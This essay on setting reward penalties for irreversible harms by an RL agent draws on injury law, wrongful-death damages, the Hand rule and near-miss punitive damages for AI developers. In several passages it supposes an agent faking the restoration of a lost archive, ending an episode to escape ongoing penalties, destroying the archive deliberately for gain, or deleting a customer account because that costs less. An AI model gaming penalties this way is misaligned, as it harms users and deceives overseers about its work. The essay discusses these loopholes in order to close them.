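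*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that leaves the reward unchanged and applies advice when the agent picks an action. The agent learns a separate score from the advice, adds it to the Q-values and reduces its weight to zero over a set number of episodes. In a tiny grid where the advice pointed away from the goal, the agent still found the best route. Good advice sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. The paper also shows that an earlier method, which turned advice into a constantly changing potential, could settle on the wrong policy. Agents using a corrected version of that method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice was good.

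Their tasks did not include a rare, permanent harm, and fading the advice is riskier when one is possible. If the advice stops the agent from ever erasing the archive, the Q-value for erasing stays at its starting value, and the agent may erase the archive once the advice is gone. The designer can prevent this by including simulated erasures in the training data while the advice is still strong.

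## Lump sums and periodic payments in injury law

A court that finds a defendant liable for a lasting injury faces much the same choice as the designer of a reward. Suppose an accident leaves someone needing £100,000 of care a year. The court can order a single payment to cover all the years ahead, like the one-time penalty K, or a payment every year, like the ongoing penalty c. Either way, the prospect of paying gives people a reason to avoid causing such accidents.

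### How instalments arose

Until 1988, English courts always awarded damages as a lump sum, according to Lewis (2006) in *The Politics and Economics of Tort Law*. In a 1927 case, judges called a continuing duty to pay "quite improper and illegal". LSU Law's *Lump Sum Payments* explains that a single sum is appealing because it closes the case. The claimant can't come back for more if the injury gets worse, and the defendant can't reclaim money the claimant turns out not to need. But because neither side gets a second chance, both have reason to exaggerate.

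In the United States, instalments grew out of private settlements. Claims Journal's *The Beginnings of Structured Settlements* (2013) dates them to the early 1970s, when insurers had to start allowing for future medical treatment. In a *structured settlement*, the claimant agrees to take some of the money in instalments, usually from an *annuity*, a contract under which a life insurer takes a lump sum and pays an income, often until the recipient dies.

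Tax law made periodic payments attractive when the defendant arranged them. Plant (1984), in *Periodic Payment of Damages for Personal Injury*, gives the example of a disabled 35-year-old who has 39 years to live and receives $1 million for future losses. The money buys an annuity of $93,000 a year. He owes about $18,000 a year in tax if he buys the annuity himself, but nothing if the defendant arranges it. Congress wrote this exemption into law in 1982. A practitioner whom Plant interviewed put the value of new arrangements at $70 million in 1980 and $1 billion in 1982.

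Britain imported structured settlements in the late 1980s, but either side could refuse one, and lump sums remained the norm. In 2001–02 the National Health Service paid more than 500 claims above £100,000, and fewer than a tenth of them involved a structured settlement. Since April 2005, a judge who awards damages for future financial loss has had to consider a *periodical payments order*, and can impose one even if both sides object. The judge works out what the claimant needs each year without first calculating a lump sum. The payments normally rise with retail prices and can continue until the claimant dies, so the defendant takes on the risk that the claimant lives a long time or that inflation is high.

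Courts decide fewer than 2% of claims, and the rest settle. Lewis expected the new power to matter mainly as a threat. A claimant who would rather have a lump sum can threaten to seek a court order, and an insurer that wants to end the claim may then offer more.

### Rea's case for the lump sum

The usual argument for instalments is that nobody knows how long the claimant will live or how much care they will need. Plant imagines an award based on 30 more years of life for a claimant who dies after three. The heirs keep the money meant for the other 27 years of treatment. If the claimant instead lives for 40 years, the last 10 have no funding. LSU Law's *Structured Settlements* describes a real case of early death, in which a quadriplegic claimant died shortly after signing a settlement with more than $1 million for future care. A claimant might also spend a lump sum too soon.

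Samuel Rea answered these arguments in *Lump-Sum versus Periodic Damage Awards* (1981), and Arlen (1998) and Visscher (2008) summarize his reasoning in surveys both titled *Tort Damages*. Rea mainly argues that a claimant who wants an income can use the lump sum to buy one. Switching to periodic awards therefore can't make claimants better off in advance, and a private insurer is better suited than a court to administer payments for decades. This depends on whether claimants can buy the insurance at a reasonable price. An annuity covers a long life but not an unforeseen operation, and in Plant's example the claimant who buys his own annuity loses about a fifth of his income to tax.

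Rea also argued that a defendant who dislikes risk would rather pay a certain sum than an uncertain series of payments with the same average, and might buy insurance against the uncertainty, which adds to the cost of the accident. This may matter less to a large insurer, but Lewis found that insurers had practical objections too. They have to keep files open for decades and set aside reserves for a liability of unknown size. Many also pass the part of any claim above a threshold, often about £2 million, to a second insurer, and it isn't obvious when a series of annual payments crosses it.

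His other two arguments are that payments based on the claimant's actual losses require someone to keep checking those losses, which costs money and intrudes on the claimant's privacy, and that they weaken the claimant's incentive to recover.

Forecasting errors matter a great deal to claimants but much less for deterrence. Arlen and Visscher both cite Kaplow and Shavell's 1996 result that if injurers can't know in advance how much harm they will cause, awards that are right on average give them the same incentive as awards that are right in every case. A driver deciding how fast to go doesn't know whether a person they might hit would live for three more years or fifty, so basing awards on the average is enough for deterrence.

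Errors don't cancel out when they all point the same way, and awards that are consistently too low weaken deterrence. Visscher reports a 2002 study of awards for lost earnings in England and Wales, which found that 88% were too low. More than half of those claimants should have received at least 50% more. According to the study, the awards were too low because courts underestimated both how much earnings grow over a career and how much a lasting disability reduces them.

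### Early spending

Supporters justified the 1982 tax exemption mainly by arguing that many claimants wasted their lump sums and ended up on public benefits. The usual statistic is that 90% have nothing left after five years.

Babener (2009), in *Justifying the Structured Settlement Tax Subsidy*, tried to find the source of this figure and couldn't. A 1978 trade article attributed it to a life insurance underwriter, who mentioned industry studies without naming any. A magazine repeated the figure, and Plant took it from there. A former executive of the structured settlement trade association told Babener that he had spent years looking for the study and believed it didn't exist.

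The existing studies are weak evidence about modern claimants. In a 1936 study of 322 injured American workers, only 30% had any of their lump sum left at the final interview. But their cases had closed between 1930 and 1933, during the Depression, and the average payment was $3,751. A 1959 Michigan study, which Plant cites as a warning, found that about 40% of recipients did not save the money to replace lost wages. Some used it to pay off a mortgage or other debts, which may have been sensible.

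Several later studies from Britain, Canada and Australia suggest that recipients use the money responsibly. Ireland's Law Reform Commission reviewed some of this research and concluded that people with very large awards were the least likely to waste them. Babener concludes only that nobody has shown how common early spending is, and doesn't call it a myth, since many practitioners on both sides report having seen it.

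People who chose instalments already differed from people who chose lump sums, so comparing the two groups would not settle the matter. Born and Puelz (2016), in *Are Preferences for Structured Settlements Consistent with the Loss-Minimization Objective*, examined a large sample of closed insurance claims in Texas. They found that structured settlements were more likely when the claimant's life span and future needs were harder to predict, and when damages were higher. Lump sums were more likely when financial losses made up more of the total. This fits the forecasting argument fairly well, since people chose instalments where a single estimate was most likely to be wrong. It also gives some support to Rea's view that those who need an income can arrange one without a court order.

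### Awards that can change

Suppose a claimant earned £40,000 a year before the accident and can now earn £15,000. If the defendant has to make up the difference each year, the claimant receives £25,000. If the claimant retrains and earns £25,000, the payment falls to £15,000. Total income is £40,000 either way, so the claimant gains nothing by retraining. With a lump sum, the claimant would keep the extra £10,000 a year.

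Fixed instalments of £25,000 a year would have the same effect as the lump sum. The problem Rea identified comes from tying payments to the claimant's actual losses, which instalments don't require.

British law mostly avoids the problem by making awards hard to revise. Lewis describes two ways in which payments under an order can change:

- A *stepped* order sets increases or decreases for particular dates, such as when the claimant would have been promoted. The change happens on that date whether or not the expected event does.
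- A *variable* order lets the parties return to court if the claimant's condition gets much worse or much better, but only in a way that the court anticipated in the original order.

A stepped order does not affect the claimant's incentives, but it will be wrong whenever the forecast is wrong. A variable order can weaken the claimant's incentive to recover, and it gives the defendant a reason to watch the claimant for signs of improvement. Ministers expected few variable orders. An older procedure, which lets claimants return for a second lump sum if they develop a specified complication such as epilepsy, had led to only about 450 orders in two million cases over three years.

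Revision also affects the payer. If payments fall when the claimant recovers, the defendant has a financial reason to fund good rehabilitation, but also to argue that the claimant is healthier than they seem. Similarly, an agent can end an ongoing penalty by restoring the archive or by faking the restoration. In injury law, however, much of the recovery depends on the claimant, who receives the money, so a revisable award can discourage recovery, whereas the penalized agent in the server room may be able to make the repair itself, so a revisable penalty encourages repair.

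### Who pays, and when

A structured settlement is usually a one-time penalty for the defendant, even though the claimant is paid over time. Babener describes the usual arrangement, in which the defendant transfers a sum to a structured settlement company and has no further payments to make. The company buys an annuity, and a life insurer then pays the claimant.

| Arrangement | Defendant pays | Claimant receives | Who bears the risk of a long life |
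|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Once | Once | Claimant |
| Lump sum, claimant buys a lifetime annuity | Once | Instalments | Life insurer |
| Structured settlement with a lifetime annuity | Once | Instalments | Life insurer |
| Periodical payments order, defendant pays directly | Instalments | Instalments | Defendant |

Deterrence depends on what the defendant expects to pay, so the first three arrangements deter equally if they cost the defendant the same. A court worried that the claimant will spend the money too soon can arrange for the claimant to receive it in instalments without changing the defendant's incentives.

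What the injurer pays and what the victim receives can differ in amount as well as timing. Visscher points out that prevention requires injurers to pay for the harm but doesn't require victims to receive the money. The state could, for example, collect a fine on top of the damages. One objection is that the two sides could avoid the fine by settling privately. Arlen reports that Shavell's answer is for courts to enforce only registered settlements and collect the fine at registration. A defendant who settled in secret would then risk being sued anyway.

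When the defendant does pay in instalments, deterrence depends on how the defendant values the future. For instalments of £100,000 a year for 40 years, rising with prices, the equivalent lump sum at the current British discount rate would be about £3.6 million. A company that discounts future costs at 5% a year above inflation would value the instalments at only £1.7 million, so they would deter it less than half as much as the lump sum. The same mismatch arises when a designer converts a penalty using one discount factor and trains the agent with another.

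The defendant may also not be around to make later payments. For example, a company might have £4 million in assets and owners who plan to close it in five years. A lump sum would take most of the assets at once, while annual payments would take £500,000 before the company closed and leave the owners the rest. Plant says settlements normally don't rely on a defendant's unsecured promise, because the risk of bankruptcy is too great. In Britain, a judge can order periodical payments only if their continuity is "reasonably secure", for instance because a government body will make them or a compensation scheme covers the insurer. Otherwise, the defendant may have to buy an annuity.

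Buying the annuity deals with both problems because the defendant pays the whole cost before it can discount the later payments or disappear, although some harms are too large for it to cover even at the start. But the defendant no longer saves anything if the claimant recovers.

### How much depends on the discount rate

To calculate a lump sum, British courts multiply the annual loss by a number called the *multiplier*. Cropper and Wass (2009), in *Periodical payments awards and the transfer of risk*, explain that the multiplier takes into account that the claimant gets the money early and can invest it. The lump sum plus its investment returns should be just enough to cover the loss for as long as it is expected to last. The assumed return, after inflation, is the *discount rate*.

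In England and Wales, the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, sets this rate. The government's page *Personal Injury Discount Rate* gives it as 0.5%, effective from 11 January 2025. The law requires a review at least every five years, and Mahmood (2024), then Lord Chancellor, started the latest one in July 2024. Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same rate in September 2024, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Personal Injury discount rate increased to +0.5%* (2024).

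The rate has changed several times. With the dates from Insurance Times (2024), a loss of £100,000 at the end of each year for 40 years comes to:

| Discount rate | In force | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2001 to 2017 | £2.5 million |
| −0.75% | From 2017 | £4.7 million |
| −0.25% | For about five years, to January 2025 | £4.2 million |
| 0.5% | Since 11 January 2025 | £3.6 million |

A negative rate means safe investments are expected to lose value after inflation, so the lump sum has to be larger than the £4 million the payments add up to.

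Every row describes the same injury. Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 0.5% raises the award by 44%, and the effect grows with the length of the loss. For a 20-year-old man with a lifelong loss, Lewis gives multipliers of 31.3 at 2.5% and 53.7 at 0.5%, an increase of 72%. An annual discount rate of r corresponds to γ = 1/(1 + r), so for a loss that never ends, the conversion formula simplifies to K = c/r. With c = £100,000, K is £4 million at 2.5% and £20 million at 0.5%, five times as much. If the rate is zero or negative, no finite lump sum can cover a loss that never ends.

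A mistake in the official rate affects every large award in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. When the rate was 2.5%, the Government Actuary thought the true return after tax and inflation was nearer 1.5%. On that view, the 40-year award should have been about £3.0 million instead of £2.5 million, and defendants in such cases were paying about 16% too little.

In a periodical payments order, the judge sets the annual amount directly, so there is no need for a discount rate, but the judge must still decide how the amount will grow. Earnings have tended to rise about 2% a year faster than retail prices, and carers' wages are a large part of the cost of care. If care costs follow earnings while the payments follow prices, the payments cover two thirds of the cost after 20 years and half after 35. When Lewis wrote, the courts had not yet decided when to use a different index. A designer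 who fixes c at the start has the same problem if the harm grows over time, for example as more people need the missing archive.

### Where the comparison with reward stops

A reward penalty compensates nobody, so early spending, unexpected care costs, and the claimant's privacy and incentive to recover have no counterpart in reward design. Rea's point about risk-averse defendants also does not apply if training maximizes expected return, because the agent then treats a certain penalty of 100 and an even chance of 0 or 200 as equally bad.

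The discount rate still matters. Courts base it on the claimant's investments, but a reward designer has to use the penalized agent's own rate, which is the discount factor used in training.

The result about average awards carries over to reward design if the agent can neither predict nor influence how long an archive will stay lost. A designer who doesn't know the duration can then set K to the expected total of the ongoing penalty. If the agent can influence the duration, an average penalty gives it no reason to shorten the loss.

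An agent that can end the episode can avoid ongoing penalties, just as the company whose owners plan to close it can avoid periodic payments. Charging the full amount at the time of the harm prevents both, but the payer then gains nothing if the injured person recovers. Courts that value finality accept this, whereas a designer can restore the incentive to help with recovery by using the refund described earlier.

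## Damages for wrongful death

Damages for a lasting injury are based on continuing losses, such as the cost of care, lost earnings and pain. If the victim dies, the care and the pain stop. Suppose a careless driver leaves a pedestrian needing $100,000 of care a year for 40 years, or $4 million before discounting. If the crash had killed the pedestrian immediately, there would have been no care to pay for. A court that counts only continuing losses can therefore make a driver pay less for killing someone than for severely injuring them.

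An ongoing penalty has the same fault when the episode ends at the harm, because the penalty then stops accumulating. American lawmakers have worked on the legal version of this problem since the 1840s, mostly by adding other people's losses to the damages.

### From no claim to a limited one

Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, describes the old common-law rule that if a victim died before recovering damages, the right to sue ended for the victim and for any relatives or dependents. An injurer therefore often paid much less for killing someone than for injuring them.

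In the nineteenth century many American states passed statutes to change this. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) distinguishes two types. A *wrongful-death statute* lets dependents recover their own losses, such as the support they would have received. A *survival statute* lets the victim's estate recover what the victim lost between the injury and the death, such as medical expenses and wages. Most states now have one or both, but most of those states award nothing under either type for what the victim lost by dying.

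New York passed the first American wrongful-death statute in 1847, and it still limits families to financial losses. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Grieving Families Act 2026*, a New York injury lawyer's account, explains what that means in practice:

- A child has no earnings history, and the law deducts the projected cost of raising the child.
- A retired person's death brings little beyond funeral expenses and lost household services.
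- A stay-at-home parent is worth what it costs to hire someone for the childcare and housework.

The estate can also claim for pain the victim felt before dying, so an instant death costs the injurer less than a slow one. Neither claim covers the family's grief, as Barclay Damon's *NYS Governor Hochul Vetoes Proposed Grieving Families Act* (2023) points out. According to Newsday, only two other states, Alabama and Delaware, bar claims for grief.

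New York's legislature has passed a bill to change this four times, and Governor Kathy Hochul has vetoed it each time, most recently in December 2025. That version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the estates, powers and trusts law* (2025), would have deleted "pecuniary" from the rule on which injuries count, allowed compensation for grief and lost companionship, and given families three years to sue instead of two. MLMIC, a malpractice insurer that opposed the bill, reports in *Open Bar* (2026) that neither house voted on it in 2026, so it is inactive until the 2027 session.

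Opponents of the Grieving Families Act have always objected to its cost. NY1's *Hochul vetoes Grieving Families Act for a third time* (2024) reported that they cited an estimate that medical liability premiums would rise by 40%, which supporters disputed. Higher premiums are one way larger awards could make hospitals more careful, but only if insurers charge careless hospitals more than careful ones. If every hospital pays the same increase, the bill would compensate families but do little to deter carelessness.

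The 2025 bill would also have applied to deaths as far back as January 2022. That would have helped the families, but higher damages can't prevent a death that has already happened. The bill would still have allowed damages only for survivors' losses, so a defendant who killed someone with no close survivors would still have owed little in damages.

### Four ways to measure the loss

Wrongful death awards can vary widely when they depend on earnings. Posner and Sunstein report that the fund Congress created for families of the September 11 victims paid between $250,000 and $7.1 million per family, with an average of about $2.1 million. The non-economic part was a flat $250,000 per victim, plus $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each child, so most of the variation came from expected earnings. This may be a fair way to replace lost income, but it is a strange guide to safety spending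 because it would justify spending 28 times as much to protect one office worker as another.

A second measure adds the survivors' grief, as the New York bill would have done. A third counts the victim's own lost enjoyment of life, which lawyers call *hedonic* loss. *It's a Wonderful Life* (McClurg, 1990) and *Hedonic Damages for Wrongful Death* (O'Connor, 1990) both argue that courts should award it, largely because injurers otherwise have too little reason to avoid killing people. The dead person can't benefit from the money, so the case for this measure depends more on deterrence than on compensation.

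Regulators use a fourth measure, the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on how much money people accept for taking a small risk. If 10,000 workers each accept $600 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they receive $6 million in total, and on average one of them dies as a result. The value is then $6 million, roughly the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was using for every life when Posner and Sunstein wrote.

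| Measure | Child | Retired person living alone | High earner with a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors' financial loss | Very little | Little beyond the funeral | Often millions |
| The same, plus grief | Much more | Depends on who survives | More |
| Victim's lost enjoyment | High, with many years left | Lower, with fewer years left | In between |
| Uniform statistical value | About $6 million | About $6 million | About $6 million |

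Courts generally ignore the victim's own loss, while regulators count only that loss. Posner and Sunstein think both leave out something important. They propose that courts keep compensating dependents for their losses and add damages for the victim's loss, adjusted to the individual. They estimate that this would at least double the average award.

Cooter's figures on actual awards also suggest that courts award less than the social cost of a death. In a large 1996 survey of state courts, the median award was $927,125 in 28 motor-vehicle cases involving a death and $725,825 in 44 malpractice cases. US government studies put the social cost of a traffic death at about $2.5 million in 1994. The comparison is rough, since the samples are small, some accidents killed more than one person, and some plaintiffs may have won on a different claim. A few very large awards also made the averages much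 higher than the medians.

One problem with the statistical value of a life is that it varies with the people who take the risk. Arlen reports Viscusi's finding that workers' choices imply a value of about $6.4 million on average, but $1 million or less in high-risk jobs and $10 million or more in very safe ones. This may be partly because poorer people accept dangerous work for less money.

Pressman, in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, objects to basing damages on the victim's wealth. A poor victim may lose just as much by dying as a rich one, and paying $1 million means much less to a billionaire than to a taxi driver. He thinks damages should reflect both the wellbeing the victim lost and what money is worth to the person paying. Economists usually reply that poor people would prefer cash to very expensive safety measures, but this reply is weaker here because people exposed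 to a stranger's driving don't get the cash.

A reward designer has a simpler version of this problem, because the effect of a penalty depends on the agent's other rewards. If two agents can destroy the same archive and one agent's other rewards are ten times larger, its penalty must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

### What deters and what a victim would insure for

Viscusi accepts the value of a statistical life as a guide to how careful people should be. But Cooter reports that Viscusi opposes awarding it as damages because it would give victims too much insurance.

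Arlen argues that people buy insurance to have money when they need it most. Someone with no heirs gets nothing from money paid after death, so they have no reason to buy life insurance, while a parent might want $1 million to replace income the family would lose. Deterrence calls for a larger sum, for which Arlen gives estimates of $3 million to $6 million, because the injurer has to face the full loss from the risk, including the value people place on staying alive. When businesses pass the cost of such awards on in their prices, customers are in effect buying more life insurance than they would choose.

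The conflict may be smaller in practice than it looks. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, injurers take proper care and nobody pays damages. When an injurer does pay, the victim's side receives less than the injurer spends. Arlen cites evidence that awards for pain and suffering roughly equal lawyers' usual fees, which leaves many claimants with little more than compensation for their financial losses. The state could also collect part of the sum as a fine. Even after fees, though, an award of several million dollars would often exceed what people would insure for.

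Since nobody receives a reward penalty, the designer can use the deterrence figure alone.

### Cooter's method

Arriving at that figure is harder. A court can't ask how much money would make parents indifferent to the death of their child, since for most parents no such sum exists. Jury instructions don't help much. In Massachusetts, jurors are told to use their common sense. The Los Angeles instruction that Cooter quotes lists factors to consider, including the victim's age, health, earning capacity and affection, but doesn't explain how to turn them into a sum.

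Cooter's answer is to look at what people do about small risks. Even loving parents decide how much to spend on a safer car or a better child seat, and in doing so they trade money against a slight chance of death. He builds on the *Hand rule*, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947 as a test of negligence. If a precaution costs B, reduces the probability of harm by p, and the harm would create a liability of L, then a person who skips the precaution is negligent when B is less than p × L. Courts normally use the rule to judge behaviour. Cooter starts with behaviour that most people agree is reasonable and solves for the liability:

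L = B / p

If a reasonable person would spend at most $100 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, damages should be $100 ÷ (1/10,000) = $1 million.

This is the indifference test used earlier on driving rewards, solved for a different unknown. Take the return from paying for the precaution as G₀ = 0. Someone who skips it saves 100, so G₁ = 100 if nobody dies. If somebody does die, the person has still saved the 100 but owes L, so G₂ = 100 − L. The indifference point is then

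q = (G₁ − G₀) / (G₁ − G₂) = 100 / L

With L = $1 million, q is 1 in 10,000. Cooter adds a way to find the tolerable risk by asking what a precaution is worth. If the archive's owners would have the agent give up at most 10 in reward for a backup that cuts the chance of losing the archive by 1 in 1,000, K should be 10,000.

B and p have to be the cost and risk reduction of the last precaution worth taking, not the totals for all the precautions taken. Suppose three successive precautions cost $100 each and reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A reasonable person buys the first two and declines the third. Buying the second implies that L is at least $1 million, and declining the third implies that it is below $10 million. Dividing the $200 spent by the total reduction would give about $182,000, which is far too low.

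Another of Cooter's examples shows why adding up visible costs underestimates damages. An employer accidentally exposes a worker to a chemical that raises his chance of dying of lung cancer in 20 years from 1% to 2%. The worker would have paid $15,000 to avoid the exposure. That sum includes $1,000 for moving to a neighbourhood with cleaner air, $2,000 for higher insurance premiums, and $5,000 that he would have paid to avoid the anxiety. Cooter calls the remaining $7,000 the cost of *pure risk*. If the worker dies, the method gives damages of $15,000 ÷ 0.01 = $1.5 million. Leaving out the pure risk would reduce that to $800,000.

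The method's result depends heavily on which precaution the court treats as reasonable. Cooter cites Viscusi's estimates of what federal safety rules cost per life saved, which run from $100,000 for a rule on space heaters to $72 billion for one on formaldehyde. Ordinary people's choices probably vary less, but a lawyer could still pick an example that suits the case. Basing the award on several precautions would reduce the problem.

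A person who would spend at most $100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $1 million for certain death. An agent that maximizes expected return doesn't make this distinction. With a penalty of K = 10,000, it refuses a 1-in-1,000 risk of destroying the archive for a gain of 9 and accepts it for a gain of 11, as the designer intended, but it also destroys the archive on purpose for a gain of 10,001.

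Cooter excludes cases like the last one. He treats an injurer who imposes a high probability of harm as grossly negligent or worse, and says that punishing such conduct needs a separate theory. Arlen describes one, from Landes and Posner, for deliberate harms, in which damages should exceed the injurer's gain, even if that is more than the victim lost. The worst-case bounds on K given earlier set the same requirement. A designer therefore needs two figures, one from the risk people would tolerate and one from the most the agent could gain, and should use the larger.

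### Harms too large to pay for

Even a correct award has no effect beyond what the injurer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this limit. A company is *judgment-proof* to the extent that its liability could exceed its assets. Suppose a company with $10 million runs a plant that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $500,000 safety system would remove the risk. The system is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $1 million. But the company can lose at most $10 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000, and it saves money by not buying the system.

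Such a company also has little reason to insure itself fully, because much of the premium would cover liability it could never have paid. Governments usually address this before an accident happens, by requiring insurance, setting a minimum level of assets, or regulating the plant directly.

Imperfect detection makes the problem worse. When courts hold only some injurers liable, the standard correction is to divide the award by the probability of liability. Arlen cites evidence that investigators trace only 60% of substantial oil spills, and that fewer than 6% of victims of medical negligence obtain compensation. At the 60% rate, a spill that caused $100 million in harm would call for an award of about $167 million, which a company unable to pay $100 million couldn't pay either.

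The correction works better in reward design, because an agent has no bank balance to exhaust. If the designer's test detects only 60% of archive losses, and the agent can't influence which ones, dividing K = 99 by 0.6 gives a penalty of 165, which restores the average to 99 per loss. However, clipping makes the agent judgment-proof for any penalty above the limit, since the excess never reaches it.

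### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI developers. An AI disaster could do more damage than any developer or insurer could pay for, and the worst ones might leave no court to order payment. Weil therefore proposes that courts award *punitive damages*, an amount on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of the larger harm before it happens.

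For example, suppose one kind of failure causes a hundred $1 million incidents for every $10 billion disaster, and the developer can't pay more than $1 billion at a time. That leaves $9 billion of each disaster's cost unpaid. Spreading this over the hundred incidents adds $90 million to each, so the developer pays $91 million per incident. Over a hundred incidents and one disaster, it pays $9.1 billion plus $1 billion, or $10.1 billion, which equals the total harm.

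The obvious weakness is the one-in-a-hundred figure. Nobody has observed the disaster, so a court would have to rely on expert opinion, and an estimate ten times too low would cut the extra charge from $90 million to $9 million. A disaster might also come without smaller incidents first, leaving nothing to charge for. Or the developer might cheaply prevent the small failures without making the large one any less likely. The proposal works best if the same precautions prevent both.

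A bill of $91 million for a $1 million accident also gives whoever caused it a strong reason to hide it, so the charge works only if accidents are reliably reported. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive damages in this example are ninety times the compensation. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the constitutional limit.

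In training, the designer can often measure how often a risky command causes harm, while a court would have to guess. A near-miss charge is then a case of the redistribution described earlier, which penalizes the command on every use. If the command destroys the archive one time in a hundred, the penalty K = 99 becomes a charge of 0.99 per use. That charge stays within a clipping limit of 1, and the agent receives it about a hundred times for every accident. The charge has to replace K for that command, or the agent is penalized twice. It is too small to deter an action that is certain to erase the archive, which would need the full penalty of 99.

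### When the harm ends its own cost

Legal history suggests checking whether a severe harm could switch off any part of a reward function. Suppose the server agent loses 1 point for every customer request that fails. If it damages a customer's service so that 5 requests fail every hour from then on, its total discounted penalty at γ = 0.99 is 495 points. If it deletes the customer's account instead, 20 requests fail in each of the next three hours, and then the customer leaves and there are no more requests to fail, so the total is about 59 points. The penalty for deleting the account is less than an eighth of the penalty for damaging the service, even though deletion is the worse outcome.

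Raising the penalty per failed request doesn't help, because it raises both totals in proportion. The designer has to penalize the deletion when it happens, or earlier if the agent issues a command that nobody can cancel. This penalty has to bring the total above 495, so that the agent never gains by turning the smaller harm into the larger one. The designer can't calculate its full size from the failed requests, just as nobody can calculate the value of a life from medical bills that stopped at death. A better way to set it is to ask what the company would give up to reduce the risk of losing a customer.

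The comparison with death has limits. A driver who kills a pedestrian can usually go on driving, but an agent whose episode ends at the harm loses its later rewards, which the designer has to account for when setting the penalty. Many permanent harms also don't stop the penalty they trigger. If an agent is penalized for every hour the archive is missing, erasing the archive starts a penalty that continues as long as the servers run.
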